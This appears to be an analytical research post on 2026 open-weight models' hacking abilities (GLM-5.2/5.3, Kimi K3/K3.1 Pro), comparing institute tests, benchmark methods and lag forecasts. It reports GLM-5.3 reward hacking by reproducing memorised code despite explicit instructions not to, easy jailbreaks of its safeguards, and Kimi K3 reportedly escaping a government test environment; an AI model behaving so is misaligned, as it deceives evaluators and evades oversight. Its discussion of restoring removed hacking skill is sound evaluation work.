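Averaging scores across tests can also hide a jump on one of them after it has happened. DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model solved 74.2% of the tasks in Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, compared with 54.4% for its predecessor. On GPQA-Diamond, the score rose only from 89.9% to 90.9%. V4.1-Flash also scored slightly higher on Deep-SWE than the closed models Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so DeepSeek no longer lagged behind them on that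 test.

By a rough calculation, the improvement on Deep-SWE would add little to an overall score. It is a factor of 2.4 in odds, or about 150 points on CAISI's scale. If software counts for a fifth of the total and nothing else changes, the overall score rises by about 30 points, which is two weeks of progress at the average American rate. This would look like an ordinary update on the trend line, though it would matter much more to a company that pays people to write software.

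One remedy is to track each skill separately. CAISI fitted a second scale to the cyber tests alone in its assessment of GLM-5.2, and UK AISI and Barry at Epoch AI also publish separate lags for cyber skills. But even a separate cyber scale is an average. Averaging Cybench and CVE-Bench would have shown a moderate improvement for Kimi K2 Thinking over V3.1, although it improved by 14 points on one test and not at all on the other.

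## GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3: the same base model two months apart

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in its base model, training data and post-training, so outsiders can't tell which change raised the scores. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are easier to compare. GLM-5.2 came out on June 16, 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. In the model card for GLM-5.3, the technical notes that accompany the weights, Z.ai writes that both models use the same base and that "every gain comes from post-training".

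If Z.ai is right, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 are a natural experiment in which one thing changes and most others stay the same. CAISI and UK AISI had tested GLM-5.2 by July. Within weeks, Z.ai showed how much more it could get out of the same base model.

### What the July reports found

Nine days after GLM-5.2's release, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put its skills as an agent on a par with those of two leading closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about half the running cost. By then, the companies Graphistry and Semgrep had run security evaluations of the model.

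CAISI found a larger gap. Z.ai had published no cyber scores for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's tests filled a hole. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
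| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on the science questions but did much worse at writing exploits, where Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times as high. On the cyber tests combined, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but it never refused the exploit-writing tasks.

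In its own July study, AISI used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill. It rates 18 of them as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at all four levels as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. When AISI ran its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models, so the lag wasn't just a result of the small budget.

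GLM-5.2 did less well on longer attacks. AISI ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", its simulated corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. The difference affects forecasts because a developer can train a model to persist at long tasks without teaching it anything new about hacking.

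AISI based its range of 4 to 7 months on these results. The range had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI called its short-task results "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the April jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Those jumps were among the largest it had seen since it began testing.

GLM-5.2 was also cheap. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $6.12 per task, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

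### What two months of post-training added

Z.ai published cyber scores when it announced GLM-5.3. The table compares some of them with GLM-5.2's scores. The last column gives the change in the odds of success, because a rise from 5% to 28% is hard to compare with one from 77% to 85%.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command-line tasks) | 4.6% | 28.3% | 8.2 |
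| ExploitGym, two-hour limit | 29 of 869 | 105 of 869 | 4.0 |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 3.7 |
| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 19.4% | 42.5% | 3.1 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2% | 66.9% | 2.4 |
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% | 1.4 |

CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws in software, while ExploitGym and ExploitBench test whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 took first place on CyberGym, though several models scored within about a point of it. GLM-5.2 was already doing well on that benchmark, and GLM-5.3 improved more in exploitation. Even so, Anthropic's Fable 5 (78.0%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (76.5%) stayed far ahead of it on ExploitBench.

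KrASIA describes GLM-5.3 as progress in "a narrower set of capabilities", and the table supports this. The model improved only a little on the broad questions of Humanity's Last Exam but much more on long, practical tasks. This is consistent with the idea that GLM-5.2 stalled on AISI's network partly because it couldn't sustain a long plan, but does not prove it.

Axios reports that Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The company therefore almost certainly expected some improvement, although its heading for the new skills, "Emergent Cyber Capability", might suggest that they appeared by accident. Z.ai writes that the skills "developed faster than we expected".

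Some of the fourfold gain on ExploitGym could come from different test conditions. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for programming agents, at maximum reasoning effort. It names only two other models that it tested the same way on ExploitGym, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. In *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), the Italian technology company noze points out that the scores for closed models must therefore come from elsewhere. GLM-5.2's score seems to as well. Z.ai also calculated the two-hour time limit from each model's typical speed.

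### The delayed weights

Z.ai had planned to publish the weights around August 28, after two weeks of safety work. According to noze, they appeared on August 25, after a delay of 11 days.

There is little sign that the tests with security partners during the delay changed the weights. On launch day, Baptista and Chen reported scores of 84.5% on CyberGym and 54.4% on ExploitBench, and 105 and 130 tasks on the two versions of ExploitGym. The model card released with the weights gives the same numbers. Z.ai may not have rerun the benchmarks, and it could have trained the model to refuse more requests without affecting these scores. But the card mentions no safeguard added during that time, and outside testers later found the refusals easy to get past.

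The GLM-5.3 weights came with an unusual licence. A company whose group has annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model as a hosted service. This covers the largest cloud companies, which could otherwise offer the model to millions of customers. It doesn't stop a criminal from misusing a private copy, and Z.ai acknowledged at the launch that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

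By September 2, GLM-5.3 already had 94,403 downloads on Hugging Face, and one set of compressed versions, which need less memory, had another 74,544. Z.ai's smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters and no security clause in its licence, had 441,348. Most of these early downloads were therefore of a different model from the one whose scores caused the alarm.

### Testing the successor

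CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, which was 23 days after the weights appeared. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model in cyber.

The best evidence about the size of the improvement comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute, because it tested both models under the same conditions. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes the institute's October 30 report. The institute used ExploitBench, with one attempt at each task.

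The institute's first run gave the opposite result. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it couldn't have earned points for them. Only 6.4% of the recorded exchanges contained any of the model's reasoning. The institute then changed three settings in its testing software so that the models ran explicitly in reasoning mode and had access to their earlier reasoning.

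After the change, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. GLM-5.3 reached the highest of five levels in eight tasks and ran arbitrary code in seven of them. GLM-5.2 never reached that level. The institute therefore confirmed Z.ai's claim that the new model more than doubled the old one's performance on exploitation. The institute's score for GLM-5.2, 21.0% of the maximum, is also almost the same as CAISI's 21.4%.

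Changing the settings multiplied GLM-5.3's score by almost 14 and GLM-5.2's by only 1.2. An institute that stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was nearly harmless. These results support Brand and Lambert's complaint that standard tools can misrepresent a model, and they show that using the same tools for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The institute warns that failing under one set of conditions doesn't show that a model lacks the ability, since attackers can choose their own tools and methods.

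Other ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 are similar. Z.ai's score was 54.4%, or about 8.7 points. CAISI measured 61%, or about 9.8 points, by taking the best of three attempts at each task. All of these results come from V8 running on its own, without the further defences of a real browser, such as a sandbox that isolates the engine from the rest of the computer.

The Firefox attacks that Epoch AI reported targeted a complete browser and worked after a single click. They cost roughly $1,000 each, while the average ExploitBench task cost Japan's institute about $17.

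The security research company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, using 13 scenarios based on real incidents in which each step depends on earlier ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. Completing a scenario once doesn't show that the model can do it reliably, though one success may be enough for an attacker. GLM-5.3 used one compromised application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that this was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

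Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build an exploit from start to finish on its own. Simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 moderately resistant to public jailbreaks, but the two teams used different requests and techniques, so their results don't establish that the new post-training weakened the refusals. GLM-5.2 also never refused to write an exploit, so the safeguards of both models may have had the same gap.

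### Six to seven months behind, or four?

On Epoch AI's cyber index, Barry put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Counted back from its August launch, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview came out.

This seems inconsistent with the July results, in which CAISI and AISI's short tasks had already put the much weaker GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. It also conflicts with the ExploitBench scores, which were 54.4% for GLM-5.3, as reported by Z.ai, and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, as reported by CAISI. By that test, GLM-5.3 was only about four months behind.

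One reason is that the tests differ. According to Epoch AI, scores were already near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at writing exploits. The index now includes ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which separate strong models more clearly. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 was still far behind the best closed models. It completed 130 tasks in the six-hour version, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 293.

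Another reason is that models with very different scores can have the same lag in months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 100 in February and the next one scores 150 in April. Two open-weight models released in August, scoring 105 and 145, would both fall between them. A simple matching of release dates would give both a lag of four to six months, although one is 45 points behind the April model and the other is 5 points behind. Open-weight models can therefore improve a lot in two months without their lag getting shorter. This makes it unsafe to conclude from AISI's figure for GLM-5.2 and Epoch AI's for GLM-5.3 that the gap grew over the summer.

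### Answers from memory

Irregular also placed vulnerabilities in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs whose transcripts it reviewed, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the success. The remembered code gave an early clue in some runs and supported a conclusion the model had already reached in others. Reliance on remembered code is a problem in many tests of this kind. The 80% figure applies to these flaw-finding tests, not to the three attack scenarios.

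Memory helps because the original programs are public. A model that learned a popular program during training can compare the test file with the version it remembers, and any difference may be the flaw that the tester added. This doesn't work for unknown flaws in real software, because the remembered version contains them too. A model could therefore score well on such a test and be much less useful for finding new vulnerabilities.

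In its own CyberGym tests, Z.ai removed the programs' edit histories and blocked most websites to prevent cheating. These measures stop a model from looking up an answer but not from reproducing one it has memorised. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code as well.

In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so anyway and reached correct answers. Irregular treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule that the task depends on. A tester who checks only the answers would count these runs as successes.

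ExploitBench may have a related weakness because its 41 vulnerabilities are public. Japan's institute notes that a model's training data may have included analyses, fixes or even working exploits for them. The institute could not tell whether GLM-5.3 drew on such material or worked out the attacks during the test.

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so its training data can't by itself explain the difference between them. Either post-training made GLM-5.3 better at writing exploits, perhaps partly by helping it use what the base model had learned, or the post-training data contained material about these particular vulnerabilities. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right unless Z.ai describes that data.

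Evidence from outside the benchmarks suggests that much of the skill is real. Fixes that Firefox users haven't received yet are less likely to be in a model's training data than vulnerabilities that have been public for years. Z.ai also reports that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and a flaw that nobody has described can't be in the training data. But that total covers several models, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.3 added.

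### What a careful reader could have foreseen in July

Readers had little time to use the July findings. The dates below are all from 2026.

| Date | Event | Days since GLM-5.2's release |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | CAISI completes its assessment of GLM-5.2 | 22 |
| July 17 | CAISI publishes the assessment | 31 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 59 |
| August 25 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights | 70 |
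| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 93 |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its tests | 105 |
| October 16 | Epoch AI publishes its cyber lag | 122 |
| October 30 | Japan's institute publishes its comparison | 136 |

CAISI finished its work 37 days before GLM-5.3 was announced, but its summary page dates the public release of the results to July 17. That was 28 days before the announcement and 39 days before the weights were released. On October 2, Japan's institute reported that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. This was a fair reading of GLM-5.2's results, but GLM-5.3 had by then been available to download for 38 days. The institute did doubt that the finding would last, and it tested GLM-5.3 within the month.

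The timing of GLM-5.3 was fairly predictable. Z.ai had released GLM-5 in February, GLM-5.1 in early April and GLM-5.2 in June, so another model in August would have been a good guess. Z.ai had also upgraded a model quickly without a new base before, as TechBriefly (2026) reported that GLM-5.1 was a post-training refinement of GLM-5. Z.ai had also said it planned to release an open model to rival Anthropic's Fable by the end of the year, according to Note's *China's new open-source model*, a summary of Axios' June article.

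A reader could also have guessed where GLM-5.3 would improve, because GLM-5.2's scores had little room to rise on mathematics or science questions but a lot of room on exploits and long attacks.

The size of the improvement was much harder to predict. CAISI's earlier results for American models imply an average gain of about 58 points a month on its ability scale. Over the 59 days between the two GLM models, that comes to about 112 points, which multiplies the odds of success by

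10^(112/400) ≈ 1.9.

If GLM-5.2's odds on ExploitBench had grown by that factor, CAISI's score of 21.4% would have risen to about 34%, and Z.ai's score of 24.4% to about 38%. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. The same calculation gives 8% for Terminal-Bench 3.0, where GLM-5.3 scored 28.3%, and 87% for CyberGym, where it scored 84.5%. The method is crude because it applies an average trend to single tests and treats ExploitBench's partial scores as if they were solved tasks. Still, a forecast based on the general trend would have been about right on finding flaws and far too low on exploiting them.

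AISI's lag would have given a better forecast of exploit-writing, despite the institute's warning. Adding four to seven months to Mythos Preview's April release gives August to November, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score in August. It hadn't caught up on Epoch AI's broader index, so the same forecast would have been premature for cyber ability as a whole. AISI was right to be cautious, because its July data didn't show which of these would happen. Still, a defender who planned for August would have been better prepared than one who waited for firmer evidence.

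No July report estimated how much the model could improve with further training. The scores in those reports were only a minimum for what its base model could support. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored less than half of what Z.ai achieved two months later with GLM-5.3, which uses the same base.

An institute could have tried to find out by training GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in 2025. But that training hardly raised gpt-oss's scores, and a small experiment on GLM-5.2 might have been just as reassuring. Z.ai's result shows that OpenAI's finding doesn't hold for every model. The difference may come from the larger base model, the amount of training, or how much agent training each model had already received. Z.ai doesn't state on the model card how much data or computing power it used. Without those figures, outsiders can't judge whether a well-funded criminal group could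 have made a similar model from the June weights or it took a company with Z.ai's resources.

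## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: tests before and after the weights were published

CAISI and UK AISI reported on GLM-5.2 after its weights were public, but they reported on Kimi K3 before its weights were. Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. The two institutes published a joint assessment on July 23, four days before that deadline, when Moonshot AI could still have decided to keep the weights private.

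K3 also had an unusual mix of abilities. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that K3 came close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the best closed models of the summer, on popular general benchmarks. But in the joint assessment it was far behind the leading closed models at hacking. Several explanations circulated, each with different implications for Moonshot AI's next model.

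### The joint assessment

UK AISI and CAISI published results from two tests, ExploitBench and the cyber range "The Last Ones". The exact ExploitBench scores below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks ending in arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
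| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 was the best open-weight model the institutes had tested, but it was far behind the leading models. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment doesn't name the leading US models. Their average score is well above Mythos Preview's and close to the scores Z.ai later listed for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group probably included newer models. The lag in months is hard to work out without knowing which models were included.

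K3's most important result on "The Last Ones" was completing the whole attack in one of ten attempts, within the limit of 100 million tokens. Its average score doesn't show this. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

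K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

### Four days before the weights

On July 23, Moonshot AI could still act on what the institutes had found, which is the main thing supporters of testing before release ask for. The promised release date wasn't binding, and Z.ai showed in August that a developer could hold weights back for safety work. So in the earlier inequality, *p*, the chance that the result changes a decision, was above zero even for the decision to publish.

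It was probably still very small. The results were reassuring, so a company that already wanted to publish had no new reason to wait. Nobody could make it wait either. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* reports that Moonshot AI did not submit the model for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. If it had done so and waited for the outcome, it could not have published the weights before mid-August.

An alarming result would have left everyone else little time to respond. A hospital can't patch its network in four days, though a cloud company could perhaps put a filter in front of the model or decide not to host it.

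The assessment also covered only cyber. In the same post, thezvi repeats reports that K3 had no safeguards in biology, and finds it a little concerning that nobody routinely tests open models for biological risk. A biology test might have been a better use of the week, because a mistake there could do much more damage, but it would have been hard to do well in seven days. Even the cyber results were preliminary, and AISI had planned to test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

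Moonshot AI then published the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that their custom licence lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure. There is no public sign that the joint assessment changed the release plan or the model.

In August, after the release, researchers at the US company Frontier Security said that K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber tests, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026).

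### Why was a strong coder weak at hacking?

K3's weakness at hacking surprised people, because finding and exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as understanding and writing code. How weak it was remained unclear. thezvi quotes one tester who found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their security benchmarks, and another who found it about level with GPT-5.5 on a private benchmark.

The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at hacking because of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot AI of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so training data collected from Fable would contain plenty of code but very few exploits. K3 could then have learned to program like Fable without learning to hack. If that is right, the next model should stay weak at hacking as long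 as Moonshot AI depends on such outputs and the classifiers hold. Closed developers' safeguards would then protect people from open-weight models trained on their outputs, as well as from their own models.

The July scores are weak evidence for this explanation. The Decoder argues that they support it because the institutes turned off the US models' safeguards and so measured skills that outsiders can hardly access. But K3 would have scored just as low if it had lacked those skills for some other reason. thezvi thinks distillation clearly helps explain K3 but is nowhere near the whole explanation.

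Moonshot AI might also have left the skill out on purpose. The tester who preferred Grok doubted this, because removing the ability to reason about code would also hurt a model's coding scores. If the company did leave it out, the next model's hacking ability would depend on company policy, which could change at any time, and others with the weights could try to add the skill.

It is also possible that K3 ran out of tokens. thezvi describes it as slow and says it uses a lot of tokens. He adds that Moonshot AI ran all its own benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than Fable or Sol use in similar tests. A limit of 100 million tokens may stop such a model before it reaches its best result. In that case K3 already had part of the missing ability, and anyone who let it use more tokens could get that ability. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found with GLM-5.3 that a test's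 settings can matter that much.

The most mundane explanation is that K3 was not yet very good at long, difficult reasoning, which hacking tests exposed but many general benchmarks did not. thezvi quotes one user who had seen the same weakness in all open-weight models and thought they had a long way to go in reasoning. If so, more post-training might fix it fairly quickly.

### What Moonshot AI removed from K3.1 Pro

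Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next model after Kimi K3, as a service on October 24, 2026 and published the weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more computing power used for post-training, including joint reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for success) across hundreds of kinds of task. So K3.1 Pro shares a base model with K3, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 does with GLM-5.2.

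The company found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. It attributed some of the skill to security material mixed into the general data for mid-training, a stage between the first large training run and post-training, and the rest to security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems generous, since practising security tasks is a fairly direct way to learn hacking.

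Before releasing the model, Moonshot AI removed the security-related data from both training stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared the resulting model with a version trained on all the data.

The comparison used a private test built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program for running JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. The software's usual defences are switched on, and the model has to achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. These are the scores that Maier and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, report:

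| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and removing the data reduced that gain by less than ten points. Maier says the effect is smaller than the company's framing suggests, and that 81% is high for a model that anyone will be able to download.

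The effect may be even less certain than that. All four percentages fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved, though a test of 42 or 63 tasks would fit too. If there were only 21, removing the data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be luck. Moonshot AI deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because developers rarely do. Showing how much the removal achieved would take a bigger test or several training runs of each version.

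The scores also help explain why K3 was weak at exploits. Distillation can't have set a lasting limit, because K3.1 Pro became good at exploits within about three months, and Moonshot AI traces that skill to its own data and exercises. Deliberate omission of the data looks unlikely to be the main cause. Removing it from K3.1 Pro lowered the score by 9.5 points, whereas K3 scored 57 points below the full version, so a similar removal would account for only a small part of K3's weakness. A tight token budget at the institutes doesn't explain why K3 also did badly in Moonshot AI's own test. Too little post-training fits these results best, though the other causes may each have contributed.

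### How low is low enough?

Moonshot AI said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). According to Maier's summary of the company's account, K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models released three or more months earlier. Moonshot AI adds that open models also help defenders, for example when they check old software that few people review for security.

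Moonshot AI's rule also uses a moving baseline, and a looser one than OpenAI used for gpt-oss, which was compared mainly with other open-weight models. The rule allows a new release to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, as long as some closed model is better. A criminal could gain a lot from a release that met this rule, because the closed model has safeguards that a downloaded copy of the open-weight model lacks.

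K3.1 Pro would also have met the stricter standard, by Moonshot AI's own count. The version with nothing removed scored just above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, an open-weight rival, and the released version scored just below it. But each difference is perhaps one task, and nobody outside Moonshot AI can check the scores because the test is private.

Other pressures may have influenced the decision. AsiaOne reports that the week before, China had proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. Maier's account mentions the company's own measurements and its principle, but not the July assessment.

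### Could someone put the skill back?

The comparison shows how removing the data affected the model that Moonshot AI released, but not what would happen if someone else trained that model on hacking tasks, which is what matters for derivatives.

Removal may hold up better than defences added after training, as it did in the work by UK AISI, Oxford and EleutherAI. But that result depends on the model never having learned the material. K3.1 Pro is built on K3, so it probably retains whatever K3 learned about security in its first training run. Hacking is also hard to remove because it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which Moonshot AI wanted to keep.

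A tamperer also doesn't have to invent a method, because Moonshot AI has already shown that this base model reaches 90.5% with enough of the right exercises. Exercises are easy to find, since public databases describe thousands of old vulnerabilities and their fixes. The obstacle is the cost of reinforcement learning on a model with nearly three trillion parameters, which takes a large cluster of data-centre chips. Few criminal groups have such a cluster, but a state might, or a company that published its version for others to use.

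Most attackers could probably get the same benefit without any training by making more attempts. With three attempts per task, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the full version scored 90.5%. If each attempt is independent, K3.1 Pro would pass 90.5% with five attempts. It would need about six using the curve that Wallace and colleagues fitted to gpt-oss, with α = 0.5 to allow for repeated failures. So the protection may roughly double the attacker's bill. That calculation assumes all the tasks are equally hard, and it would fail if the removal had made some of them impossible.

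An institute could test this fairly simply by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on public exploit exercises and measuring how much training it takes to regain the lost points. If a few dollars' worth of training is enough, other developers should not rely on the method, but if it takes millions of dollars' worth, removal might be one of the few safeguards that still work after a model's weights are published.

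### December: level with Claude Mythos 5

On December 8, 2026, about a month after the weights came out, UK AISI reported that K3.1 Pro performed comparably to Anthropic's Mythos 5, a closed model from June, and called it the first open-weight model to reach this level (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Faisal (2026) describes the set-up and results in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*.

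The institute used three new cyber ranges with stronger defences than "The Last Ones". Both models had the same software, a standard set of hacking tools and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, but no internet access. The institute turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as released, through an API.

| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | A small company network with antivirus on every machine; the model starts inside and needs 23 steps | 3 of 10 complete, average step 20 | 2 of 10 complete, average step 19 |
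| Doing Life Advanced | The model starts outside with no passwords and one vulnerable website to attack; the machines are patched | 1 of 10 complete | 0 of 10 complete, best attempt step 21 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no deliberate way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the institute's requests, and the institute did not have to jailbreak or modify it. A criminal would therefore not need an uncensored copy for these tasks.

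"Comparable" is a fair description of these results, but ten attempts are too few to show more than that. K3.1 Pro's true success rate on Doing Life could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the institute says it can't rule out modest differences between the models. The zeros on Zero Energy are uncertain too, because a model that succeeded one time in ten would fail twelve times in a row 28% of the time. Still, both models got about equally far in the attacks on average, and those averages use every attempt, including the failures.

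Each successful run cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same, one break-in would cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed runs may well cost more, because a stuck model can keep using tokens until it reaches the limit. Even several times these amounts would be small compared with a ransom.

The attacks were easier than real ones because no person or automated system actively defended the networks, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and both Doing Life ranges contained a planted route. The networks had no cloud services. The institute did not test exploit development this time, so its results don't show whether K3.1 Pro has caught up with Mythos 5 in that skill, which K3 most clearly lacked in July.

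AISI writes that the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held", while the models anyone can download have become more capable. Its July estimate of the gap was four to seven months. K3.1 Pro appeared about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were published closer to five months after. Barry's October estimate was six to seven months, perhaps because it came before K3.1 Pro or because the tests differ.

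Meanwhile, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra models solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. According to Faisal, the institute expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models during 2027, and repeats official advice to invest in basic security controls. K3.1 Pro's failure on Zero Energy, which was the network without known weaknesses, gives that advice some support.

### What July foretold, and what it missed

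The joint assessment's finding on refusals also held for the later model. K3 attempted every kind of attack that the institutes reported in July, and K3.1 Pro did the same in December, after extensive further training. Moonshot AI continued to publish models that help with hacking, as a reader of the assessment might have expected.

The single complete run on "The Last Ones" was another reason to expect a quick improvement in long attacks. A model that completes a long attack once in ten tries already has the skills for each step and mostly lacks reliability, which post-training is good at improving. There was less reason to expect a quick improvement from GLM-5.2, which had stalled around step 11, but it improved quickly anyway.

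The main finding, that K3 was "significantly below" the frontier, was accurate, but it didn't measure how far the same base model could improve with more training. Treating it as a forecast would have meant badly underestimating the pace of improvement. Three months later, K3.1 Pro, built on that base model, was level with the closed frontier of June, at least on these ranges. A simple projection from CAISI's average rate of 58 points a month would also have been too low. At that rate, the odds of success would roughly triple in the 100 days between the two launches, taking K3's score on Moonshot AI's exploit test from 33% to 60%. K3.1 Pro scored 81%, even with the security data removed.

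thezvi did better, writing before the joint assessment came out. The post put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier in general ability, probably six, and expected open models to match Mythos in "a few months", including in the abilities that made it unusual. The argument was simply that K3 was a strong general model and that hacking is mostly coding. On this occasion a forecast from general ability beat one from the cyber scores, because K3's coding was better evidence of what it could learn than its hacking was.

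The July finding that drew most attention was that K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution in any of 41 tasks targeting V8, one of the most heavily defended programs that most people use. On Moonshot AI's own test, which counts only arbitrary code execution as success, K3 solved a third of the tasks. That test targeted different programs and was easier in some ways, since K3 got a hint and three attempts. K3 could therefore take over some software in July, and criminals can usually choose an easier target than V8.

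UK AISI did not report results for K3 on the new ranges, or for K3.1 Pro on "The Last Ones" or ExploitBench, so the only before-and-after measurement of the two models is the developer's own. Both sets of weights are public, so any institute with enough chips can still run the same test on each.

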